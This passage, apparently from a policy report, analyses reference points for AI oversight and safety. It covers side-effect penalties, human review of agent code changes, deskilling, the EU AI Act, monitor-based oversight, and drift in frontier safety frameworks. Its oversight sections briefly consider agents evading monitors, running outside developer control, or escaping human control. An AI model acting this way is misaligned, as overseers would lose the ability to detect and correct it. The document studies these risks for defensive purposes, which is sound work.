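Krakovna and colleagues expected this method to interfere with a changing world because it relies on the starting state, but a test with a moving toy train suggests otherwise. The algorithm found no evidence that Alice cared where the train was, and let it run. A cruder robot, penalized for every difference from the starting state, immediately broke the train to keep it in place.

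A robot using this method can also recognize that some changes are welcome. When the train needed a new battery, the robot supplied one, whereas robots with the usual penalties treated the used battery as damage and let the train stop. But the robot broke a vase that stood far from any route Alice would have taken, because the vase's survival was no evidence that she had taken care to avoid it. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) reproduced the successes with a deep learning version of the method, on the same toy problems.

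### Does this answer the critics of the Holocene?

Critics of the Holocene baseline say that people prospered by deliberately changing their environment. Shah and colleagues see such changes as a reason for an agent to respect the starting state, because people have already arranged it to suit themselves.

This argument mostly supports critics of the Holocene reference, because it favours a reference that moves as people rearrange the world. The robot's starting state is the world on the day it arrives, including the fields, harbours and fertiliser factories. The Holocene corresponds to the room before Alice moved in. In another of the tests, Alice has picked apples and put them in a basket, and a robot that used the earlier room as its reference would count the full basket as damage.

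It also has trouble distinguishing what people chose from the side effects of that choice. In the battery test, the algorithm inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because the final state looks almost the same whether she wanted a running train or fewer batteries. Similar reasoning about the Earth might lead to the conclusion that people like carbon dioxide in the air.

The method would also miss what defenders of the Holocene most want to protect. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that anyone wants it. The same is true of steady rainfall and intact ice sheets. The case for protecting these things has to come from evidence about what would happen without them.

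The critics' objection, though, is easier to answer for an agent's side effects than for the nitrogen limit, which restricts the harvest along with the pollution. A company that wants its agent to reorganise the whole archive can list that as a permitted change, and the starting state then protects only what the company did not ask the agent to touch. This still forbids some unrequested changes that everybody would welcome, although *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sees no need to avoid them. An agent that finds a contract in the wrong folder, for example, would have to ask before moving it.

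## Choosing a reference point for human oversight

If an agent must ask a person before it moves a file, the person can review its requests carefully when there are ten a day, but not when there are ten thousand. Someone then has to decide what purpose the requests served. A target for oversight can hold a *practice* fixed, such as having a person approve every action, or it can hold an *ability* fixed, so that people can still notice, stop and correct errors, however they organise the work.

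### What each of them protects

A practice, such as having a person approve each action, is easy to check. The log shows whether someone approved the action and who it was, so somebody can answer for a mistake. Approval in advance also gives reviewers time to catch errors before they take effect, and reviewing every day probably keeps them good at it.

However, the log doesn't show whether the reviewer understood anything, and someone who clicks "approve" every ten seconds still follows the practice. The practice also limits the amount of work to what people can read, so, like the nitrogen limit, it restricts the benefit along with the harm.

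A target for ability leaves a company free to find a better arrangement, such as software that picks out the actions most worth reviewing. It takes more work to check, because someone has to test people on errors with known answers, and the tests cover only the kinds of error the testers thought of. People can also have an ability and not use it, as when an operator who could stop a machine in two seconds is away from the controls.

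Dropping an oversight practice counts as an improvement in oversight if someone has measured how many errors people caught under it, shown that they catch at least as many under the new arrangement, and kept a way to go back. If people catch fewer, oversight has got worse, even if a manager approved the change for good reasons, though the company may still think that faster work is worth it. If nobody measured the old practice, nobody can tell whether oversight has improved or got worse. Any loss of skill that follows automation is usually unintended.

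### From 200 changes a day to 20,000

At a hypothetical software company, reviewers used to read all 200 code changes its programmers made each day. AI agents now make 20,000 changes a day, and the reviewers read 1,000 of them, or 5%.

The company can accurately report that its reviewers read five times as much as before, while a critic can just as accurately report that the share of changes they read has fallen to a twentieth, or that unread changes have gone from none to 19,000 a day. None of these figures measures how many errors people catch.

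Suppose that 1% of changes are harmful and that reviewers catch 80% of the harmful changes they read. The company could choose the 1,000 changes for review at random, or it could use software that selects 90% of the harmful changes for review.

| Each day | Before | Now, chosen at random | Now, chosen by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes read | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful changes made | 2 | 200 | 200 |
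| Harmful changes caught | 1.6 | 8 | 144 |
| Share of harmful changes caught | 80% | 4% | 72% |
| Harmful changes that get through | 0.4 | 192 | 56 |
| The same, per 1,000 changes made | 2 | 9.6 | 2.8 |

In both new arrangements, reviewers read 5% of changes, but they catch 4% of the harmful changes in one and 72% in the other. The two would score the same against a target that fixed only the share of changes read.

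Even with the software, the verdict depends on the measure. The share of harmful changes caught has fallen only from 80% to 72%, but the number that get through has risen 140-fold, mostly because there are a hundred times as many changes. If a harmful change breaks one page for one customer, the rate per thousand changes is a fair measure, since the other changes presumably do some good. If a single harmful change can let an intruder into the whole system, the total matters more, and it has risen from one every two and a half days to 56 a day.

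The 80% figure is also optimistic. Unless the company has hired more reviewers, each change now gets a fifth of the review time it used to. If rushed reviewers caught only half of the harmful changes in the review pile, 110 would get through each day instead of 56.

The software might also miss one kind of harmful change completely, so the reviewers would never see an example of it. To look for such gaps, the company can have people read a random 100 of the 19,000 unselected changes each day. Those 19,000 contain 20 harmful changes, so one would turn up only about every ten days, but without the sample the company has no estimate of what the software misses.

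The table has no row for when review happens. If reviewers used to approve changes before they went live and now read them the next morning, a harmful change may run all night before they catch it.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

In real cases, the earlier figure is often missing, but *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) includes one. The researchers studied four Polish clinics that introduced software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The clinics were in a trial in which the software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the researchers could see how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it.

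The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one *adenoma*, a growth that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, on days without the software, they found them in 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

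On the days with the software, the figure was 25.3%, an improvement of about three points over the unaided colonoscopies of the same months but a fall of about three points from the doctors' own results before the software arrived. Either difference could be due to chance, but a clinic that began measuring when it bought the software would have seen only the improvement.

Budzyń and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the randomised trials that supported these tools. In one analysis of 20 trials, AI raised detection by 8.1 points over unaided colonoscopy. If the doctors in those trials had already used AI, their unaided detection may have declined, and part of the gain could come from that lower baseline.

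There are several other ways to explain the Polish result. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, because Poland suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that busier and more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas. Osmani also doubted that people with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had perhaps changed their habits. Detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of *advanced* adenomas, the more worrying kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

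Whether a doctor has lost a skill or a habit makes little difference to a patient examined on a day without AI, but it matters a great deal for the remedy, because a habit should come back fairly quickly once the software is gone.

A later trial in Norway tested roughly that. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

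| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more with the software. Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided colonoscopies. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.)

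This is less reassuring than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the range of plausible results still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The trial was probably too small to rule out such a fall. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35% requires about 1,400 colonoscopies in each phase, and the researchers planned for 688 per group. For the less experienced doctors, the last phase came about seventeen months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

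There is little other evidence, and most of it agrees with the Norwegian trial. Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held up over three years after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on their study, calls this a reassuring signal. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked at six doctors and concluded that those who trained with AI did better later. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

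So it is plausible that people lose unaided skill, at least while they are using the tool, but nobody has established this. Colonoscopy is also an imperfect comparison for oversight, because the doctor is looking for growths, not for the software's mistakes. The two tasks overlap when the software misses a growth and the doctor has to notice it.

### What European law fixes

The EU AI Act contains both kinds of target. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the duty of human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or border control. Most of it concerns ability. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

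- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse that output;
- stop it, with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the article also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work.

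The two-person rule is simple to enforce and may achieve less than it seems to. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph will tend to make the same mistake, so the true figure could be close to one in ten.

The duties about ability have a different weakness. The article requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but it gives no number or earlier state to compare with. If a company's staff caught 80% of a system's errors in one year and 50% two years later, it wouldn't be obvious that the company had broken the rule. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well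 enough.

People who can overrule a system may still be unwilling to. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist whose comments Science Media Centre Spain also published, described a doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong. The doctor then has to defend that decision, so agreeing with the AI can feel safer, and having a stop button doesn't change that.

Article 14 was supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

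One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

If a company doesn't test its overseers until the legal duty applies, it will take its first measurement in December 2027 or later. By then its staff may have worked with AI for years, and their performance at that point will become the baseline.

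### Oversight in December 2026

At the companies that build the most capable models, AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents used internally, and developers often build these monitors from their own internal models, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). The monitors used with OpenAI's Astra also decide which actions a person may have to review. To set a target for practice, we would also need to know what share of actions a person still sees.

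The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines oversight in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) as the ability to follow what agents do as they work and, if something goes wrong, to find out how it happened. AISI's earlier *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May, drew on 25 expert interviews and also counted auditing models before release as oversight. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems.

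The institute's researchers have tracked the properties that make an AI system *monitorable*, meaning that people or software can catch it when it does something undesirable. In the newest results, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported on 2 December in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

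Even an overseer with undiminished skill would catch less here, because the systems have changed. This differs from the loss suspected in Poland, where the doctors may have changed while the patients stayed much the same. A company that measured only its reviewers' training, or only the hours they spend reading, would miss the decline in what they catch.

The finding also has a recent starting point, since the institute began this tracking after its May report, when developers were already using AI models as monitors. The data can show a decline from the oversight of 2026, but not how that oversight compares with an earlier time when people read most of what a model did.

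Replacing human readers with monitors is not necessarily a loss, since a monitor can read all 20,000 changes in the invented company and doesn't get tired. People then no longer have to spot each bad change, but they must still be able to notice when the monitor has stopped working or an agent has found a way around it.

The proposal by monika_j and Hobbhahn is useful here because it turns oversight into testable claims. One claim, about practice, is that monitors cover every place where a developer uses agents internally. Another, about ability, is that the monitors would detect an agent running outside the developer's control. A third is that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. Independent evaluators would work inside the company to check such claims, and Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions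 that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand well how effective they are.

### Losing influence by small steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the worry from one company's reviewers to whole societies. It argues that even incremental AI development could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government, eventually causing an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. This could happen without a leap in AI ability or a hostile AI system.

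The reasoning is roughly that these institutions have served people partly because they needed people. Governments depend on taxpayers and soldiers, and companies depend on workers and customers. As AI systems take over these roles, whoever runs the institutions has less reason to care what everyone else wants. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route in which AI becomes capable and widespread, employers replace workers with it, and people can no longer afford what they need to live. Since nobody intends this outcome and no single system causes it, much of the remedy, according to the paper, would probably lie in how societies integrate AI and support people, rather than in the models.

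*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They do, but the argument doesn't need progress to continue for very long. An office can keep moving decisions to the models it already has for years after they stop improving. But a long pause would limit how many roles AI could fill and give people time to notice the shift.

A more basic reply is that people can delegate a task without losing influence over it. Someone who hires an accountant stops doing the books but can still read them, ask questions and hire somebody else. On this view, handing work to AI is harmless as long as people could take it back.

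Whether they could is partly an empirical question. Suppose a tax office lets software assess every return for ten years. It still has the legal power to switch the software off, but may have no staff left who know how to assess a return. The reply holds only for offices that keep such people, and from outside they may look the same as offices that don't. It also barely addresses the economic part of the argument, because a worker who has lost all bargaining power can't get it back by remembering how to do the job.

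Kulveit and colleagues rightly call for more data collection. Their argument is a forecast, and without figures from before the change, it would be hard to distinguish a society that has delegated a lot from one that has lost control.

### What to measure before deployment

The Polish clinics could detect a possible loss only because they had three months of results from before the software arrived. For an oversight target, the equivalent measurements would include:

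- the share of planted errors that people catch, both with their usual tools and without AI;
- the time from an error to the moment somebody stops it, and then to the moment somebody has corrected it;
- the number and kinds of action people review, and how long they spend on each;
- the time staff need to take the work back if the AI is switched off for a day.

Repeating the measurements over several months helps show how much they normally vary. Recording workload matters because the effects of a jump in workload like the one in Poland would otherwise look like a loss of skill.

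A company needs about 290 planted errors before deployment and another 290 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%. The invented company could plant five a day among its original 200 changes and finish the first test in 58 working days. But it had only two real harmful changes a day, so reviewers would see more than three times as many as usual and might become unusually alert. Planting fewer errors a day over a longer period would give a more realistic result.

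The company should also keep its old records of what the systems did, so that it can later tell a change in people from a change in the systems. Suppose reviewers caught 80% of the errors in the 2026 logs and catch 60% in the 2028 logs. If the 2028 reviewers still catch 80% in comparable logs from 2026, the newer systems are probably harder to oversee, and more training would do little. If they catch only 60% in those as well, the reviewers have probably got worse.

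A comparison group would help too, if the company can find people who haven't used the AI.

An organization that has already deployed AI can still recover some of the baseline. A software company, for example, can use its records of old code changes, and of the faults people later found in them, to estimate how many harmful changes its reviewers used to approve. The estimate will be somewhat too low, because some of the faults the reviewers missed have never been found.

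## How small increases add up when the reference moves

Suppose a company's reviewers catch 80% of harmful code changes, and the company lets a new version of its review software lower that rate by at most 2 percentage points. If the company compares every version with the original 80%, the rate can never fall below 78%. But if it compares each version with the one before, the rate may fall to 60% by the tenth new version.

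### Two points at a time

If a rule allows each version to be worse than its predecessor by at most ε, the losses can add up to K × ε after K versions. Comparing every version with the same fixed reference limits the total loss from that reference to ε, however many versions there are.

If a limit is set relative to the previous release, the increases it allows compound. A risk that may rise by 5% with each release can rise by 63% over ten releases (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

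| Release | Loss allowed: 2 points from the original | Loss allowed: 2 points from the last version | Rise allowed: 5% from the original | Rise allowed: 5% from the last version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 2 points | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 points | 4 points | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 2 points | 10 points | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 2 points | 20 points | 5% | 63% |

Percentages can also obscure how much harm an increase would cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

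These are the largest losses the rules permit, and a new version could just as well be better than the last. But protections cost money and annoy customers, so a product team that is allowed to lose 2 points has some reason to do so.

Comparing each version only with the previous one also makes a decline harder to detect. Suppose the company tests each version on 1,000 planted errors. The standard error of the difference between two versions is about 1.8 points, so when the catch rate falls from 80% to 78%, roughly four in five comparisons will show no statistically significant difference. After five such falls, a comparison with the original would show a loss of about 10 points, more than five times the standard error.

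A company can also weaken a safeguard gradually over several releases. A 6-point reduction that would fail in one release can pass when split across three, because the reference moves after each release. With a fixed reference, the company would gain nothing by splitting the change.

### Drugs that are only slightly worse

Medical statisticians worry about the same drift in *non-inferiority trials*, which test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. Researchers often run such trials when giving sick patients a placebo would be unethical.

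Suppose a placebo cures 50% of patients, the existing drug cures 70%, and the trial allows a new drug to be 5 points worse. A drug that cures 65% might pass and become the standard treatment. The next trial could then accept a drug that cures 60%, and the fourth new drug might cure 50%, no better than the placebo. Statisticians call this gradual decline *biocreep*.

Losses would rarely add up that fast. A drug's maker has to show, with high confidence, that the true loss is smaller than the margin, so a drug that is 5 points worse will usually fail. A small trial counts against the new drug because it leaves too much doubt. An AI developer that reports "no significant difference" from its last model has reversed this burden of proof, and a smaller test makes it easier for a worse model to pass.

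Drug regulators also tie the margin to the older drug's proven advantage over a placebo. For an AI safeguard, the counterpart of the placebo is the same model without the safeguard, which developers can often test directly without denying anyone treatment. If an unprotected model complies with 95 of 100 harmful requests and the first safeguards cut that to 5, a later version that complies with 50 has lost half of the original protection, regardless of how many the version just before it complied with.

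If patients in both groups of these trials forget to take their pills, the two drugs will look alike even when one is much better. Similarly, a safety test so easy that every model passes will make the models look equally safe even when one is much safer.

### Replacing the reference with a bridge test

A company can't keep its first reference forever, because the old software may stop running or be unable to do the work people now need. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, calculates how much a company can lose if it replaces the reference only after a *bridge test*, a direct comparison of the new reference with the old one.

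Lonkar's paper is about agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory and tools. An agent may keep a change only if the new version is clearly better than the current one on at least one chosen task, and at most slightly worse than a fixed reference version on every protected ability. Each kept change replaces the current version, so Lonkar measures progress from a moving reference.

The bound follows from simple addition. Call the original reference R₀, its replacements R₁ to Rₖ, and the newest version A. Q is the average score on one protected ability. The newest version may score at most ε below Rₖ, and each replacement may score at most ρ below the reference it replaces, where ρ can differ from one bridge test to the next. The difference between A and the original is the sum of the steps between them:

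Q(A) − Q(R₀) = [Q(A) − Q(Rₖ)] + [Q(Rₖ) − Q(Rₖ₋₁)] + … + [Q(R₁) − Q(R₀)]

The scores of R₁ to Rₖ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The first bracket is at least −ε and each of the others is at least minus its own ρ. Therefore:

Q(A) ≥ Q(R₀) − (ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ)

If the invented company allows a drop of 2 points for the newest version and 1 point for each of three bridge tests, the catch rate can fall by at most 5 points, from 80% to 75%. If it never replaces the reference, the limit is 2 points. If it replaces the reference after every release and allows 2 points each time, the limit reaches 20 points by the tenth release, which comes after nine bridge tests. The limit would be the same if the company compared each version with the last.

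Bridge tests therefore measure the drift without stopping it. To stop it, the company would have to cap the total, for instance by deciding in advance that all the bridge tests together may use at most 3 points.

Checking a small tolerance takes many test cases. In Lonkar's planning example, with three measures and a 5% chance of error across the whole series of tests, the first comparison needs about 85,000 test cases per measure and the hundredth about 232,000. Later tests need more because each one gets a smaller share of the 5%. Those figures assume the true score is 10 points clear of the threshold. If the new reference is exactly as good as the old one and the tolerance is 1 point, the same formula gives about 8.5 million test cases per measure for the first comparison.

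Lonkar's formulas are deliberately cautious. With the usual formula for a single comparison, about 20,000 planted errors per version would give an 80% chance of passing. Even that is far too many for human reviewers who see five planted errors a day. A company with only a few hundred test cases has to allow larger tolerances, so it should replace its reference less often.

The bound holds only under several conditions:

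- The measure and the population of test cases stay the same through the whole series.
- The company settles on each new version before it draws fresh test cases, and never uses those cases to improve that version.
- All the tests, including the bridge tests, share one allowance for error.
- Whoever scores the tests is reliable, or the company has measured how far their scores are off.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. If the 2026 tests use changes written mostly by people and the 2028 tests use changes written by agents, a 1-point loss on each can't be added to make a 2-point loss, because the tests measure different things. Planetary boundaries researchers had this problem when they replaced the control variable for fresh water. An average score is also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters, and Lonkar recommends separate hard limits for those.

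Lonkar tested the method only in simulation, without a real agent. In one condition, an automated judge overrated harmful changes by 25 points. Without a correction for this bias, the method accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated runs. With the correction, it accepted none. But when the sample used to measure the bias was unrepresentative and showed a bias of only 5 points, the corrected method accepted a harmful change in every run. The mathematics is sound, but nobody yet knows whether a company could meet its conditions at a reasonable cost.

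### Five models, each a little risky

An industry can drift away from its earlier standard in the same way a single company can, if each developer's starting point is the world as its competitors have left it.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether they use a pre-AI or post-AI baseline. Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year without AI, five developers release one model each, and each model makes another 4 attacks possible.

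| Model | Successful attacks a year | Increase over the pre-AI baseline | Increase over the post-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 104 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 108 | 8 | 4 |
| Third | 112 | 12 | 4 |
| Fourth | 116 | 16 | 4 |
| Fifth | 120 | 20 | 4 |

If the limit is an increase of 10, the third model exceeds it when the increase is measured from the pre-AI baseline, but no model exceeds it when measured from the post-AI baseline, even though attacks have risen by a fifth. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, after the frog that supposedly fails to notice the water getting hotter.

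Awkwardly, the pre-AI baseline also requires only the third developer to stop, even though it did exactly what the first did. As with the rule about remaining forest, somebody still has to decide who cuts back. This may be why the paper recommends that developers not only state which baseline they use but also prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

A post-AI baseline can also be ambiguous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that it may include the company's own earlier models or only those of its competitors. If one company had released all five models in the table, including its earlier models in the baseline would give an increase of 4 every time, while excluding them would give increases of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20.

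### What the competitor clauses allow

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 explicitly or implicitly compared their risk with that of competitors' models. They remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

Four of the six gave little detail in their 2025 texts:

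- Google DeepMind could lower the security around a model that was no more capable than public models with weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the company a lower score for risk tolerance partly because this version allowed comparisons with competitors to justify a release.
- Meta counted a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model".
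- Microsoft looked at what a model added to existing tools, including models whose weights anyone can download.
- Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools, which may or may not include other companies' models.

Read literally, Meta's definition has the odd result that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither counts as critical, because for each model, the catastrophe could happen without it.

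OpenAI's clause, in the marginal risk section of its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, is more careful. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) described the April 2025 document as still "the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks.

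The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. That version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. The October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the same capability thresholds without equivalent protections.

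The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It no longer contains that permission or the promise to bring the risk from Anthropic's own models down to an acceptable level whatever competitors do. Anthropic describes the old promise as made "without regard" to other developers, which overlooks the exception. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit unilaterally to the second part.

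An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in response to competitors. The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
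| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can argue this strongly | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race against a careless competitor. The second commitment no longer applies if even one developer has weak protections, or if there is no strong evidence about that developer. Anthropic's own plan still applies, including a promise to maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological weapons.

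The appendix adds that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases. On 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the stated reason was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. So a developer can pause when no clause requires it, but outsiders can't count on a pause when the policy leaves the decision to the company.

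A footnote in Anthropic's policy still uses a fixed reference. To judge whether a model could replace the rare experts needed for new biological weapons, Anthropic compares against, for example, a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic therefore uses a fixed reference to decide how dangerous a model is, but a partly moving one to decide how much protection to promise.

### Does strictness achieve anything if a rival is careless?

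The case for the moving comparison is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. A developer controls only its own models, so the useful comparison is one that shows what its own decision changes. If anyone can download an unprotected model that explains how to make a certain poison, a second model's refusal to explain it prevents few poisonings and also hinders honest chemists.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that a developer may be unable to keep to a fixed standard for long if other companies proceed with weaker safeguards. Anthropic goes further, arguing that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

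Williams and colleagues accept that the reasoning is intuitive, but ask what it would take for the total risk to stay the same. For misuse, attackers would have to know about the careless rival's model and be able to switch to it easily. Suppose that 70 of 100 would-be attackers meet both conditions. Strict safeguards on the second model still stop the other 30, though they would stop more if the rival's model didn't exist. As the rival's model becomes better known, the safeguards will stop fewer attackers, and the argument for relaxing them will get stronger.

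The number of users matters more for accidents, such as bad health advice. Suppose a careless company has 20 million users and its model seriously harms 5 in a million each year, or 100 people. A careful company has 200 million users and its model harms 1 in a million, or 200 people. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards until its model harms 4 in a million, the model is still safer per user than its rival's. But it now harms 800 people a year, and the total for both companies has tripled from 300 to 900.

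Two models can also be more dangerous together than either is alone. Imagine an attack with two stages. One model succeeds at the first stage half the time and at the second a tenth of the time, and the other model has these rates reversed. An attacker who uses only one of the models succeeds 5% of the time, but one who uses each model for its stronger stage succeeds 25% of the time. A developer that released the second model could truthfully say it was no riskier than the first.

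Williams and colleagues point out that two AI models, each with a 1% chance of escaping human control, carry about twice the risk of one. By the same reasoning, ten such models would carry a risk of nearly 10% if they fail independently. If every developer trains models in much the same way, so that they would all fail for the same reason, the later ones add less risk.

The comparison also requires a developer to know how capable a rival's model is and how well its safeguards work. Companies find this hard even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. A rival's safeguards are even harder to judge, because companies keep some of them secret and outsiders see only how the model behaves.

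Honest mistakes about rivals also tend to push standards down. Suppose a company estimates what share of harmful requests each of five competitors blocks, and its estimates typically miss by 5 points either way. Even if all five are equally safe, the one that looks worst will, on average, look about 6 points worse than it is. A company that uses the weakest competitor as its reference would then lower its safeguards even though no competitor had weakened theirs.

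Even when every estimate is right, judging each increase separately can miss the harm they cause together. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but the worker would have stayed healthy if all five had protected their workers. Some courts hold every operator liable in such cases, and Williams and colleagues suggest that courts could apply the same reasoning to AI companies.

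The moving comparison therefore measures, as intended, what one developer changes if all the others stay as they are. An industry or a regulator can't use it to judge whether the total is acceptable. For that, they need a reference that no single developer's release can shift.

### One step above the rival

OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the careless developer to avoid a race to the bottom. Whether this works depends on which other developers make the same promise and how well they can judge one another.

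Suppose two companies have each promised to relax their safeguards only if a rival is less protective, and to stay more protective than that rival. One blocks 90% of harmful requests and the other blocks 80%. The first may relax to 81%, but the second can't relax at all because it has no less protective rival, so the decline stops there. Without the promise, the two could keep relaxing their safeguards in response to each other.

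If a third company has promised nothing and blocks 40%, the other two may both relax to 41%. If the third then drops to 10%, they may drop to 11%. The promise always keeps them above the least careful developer, but that developer sets the level for all three. OpenAI's other condition, that relaxing must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, would probably rule out a drop this large at once. It is less clear that it would rule out twenty small drops, since each could be too small to count as meaningful. OpenAI could close this gap by adding up all its adjustments since a stated date and judging the total.

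Errors can restart the decline even between two companies that both keep their word. Suppose both block 90%, each underestimates the other by 5 points, and each stays 1 point above its estimate. The first company thinks the second blocks 85% and relaxes to 86%. The second then thinks the first blocks 81% and relaxes to 82%. After ten such moves, one of them blocks only 50%, and each believes it has been the more careful one throughout. If each had stayed 6 points above its estimate, neither would have relaxed. The promised margin therefore has to be larger than the likely error, and "more protective" does not specify a margin. OpenAI's requirements to confirm the facts rigorously and to share information should reduce the error.

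Competition can also raise standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices spread because they attract staff and customers. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Amodei has a stake in this claim and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that job candidates can see. Amodei admits that the approach works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

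Anthropic's commitment to copy better protections is a moving reference that can only move up. The French rule for trams works similarly when each new project starts from newer standards. A developer can combine such a rule with a fixed minimum, so that a careful rival raises the developer's standard but a careless one can't lower it below the minimum.

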